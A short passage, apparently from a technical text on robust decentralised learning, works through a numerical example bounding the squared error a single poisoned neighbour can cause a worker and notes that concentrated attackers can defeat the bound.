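For example, suppose a worker has four honest neighbours and one poisoned one, each with a weight of 0.1, and every honest difference has length 1. The squared error is then at most 2·0.1·0.4 = 0.08, whatever the poisoned neighbour sends. The bound depends on the weight of each worker's poisoned neighbours, so having few attackers in the whole network does not guarantee a small error if they are concentrated around a few workers.
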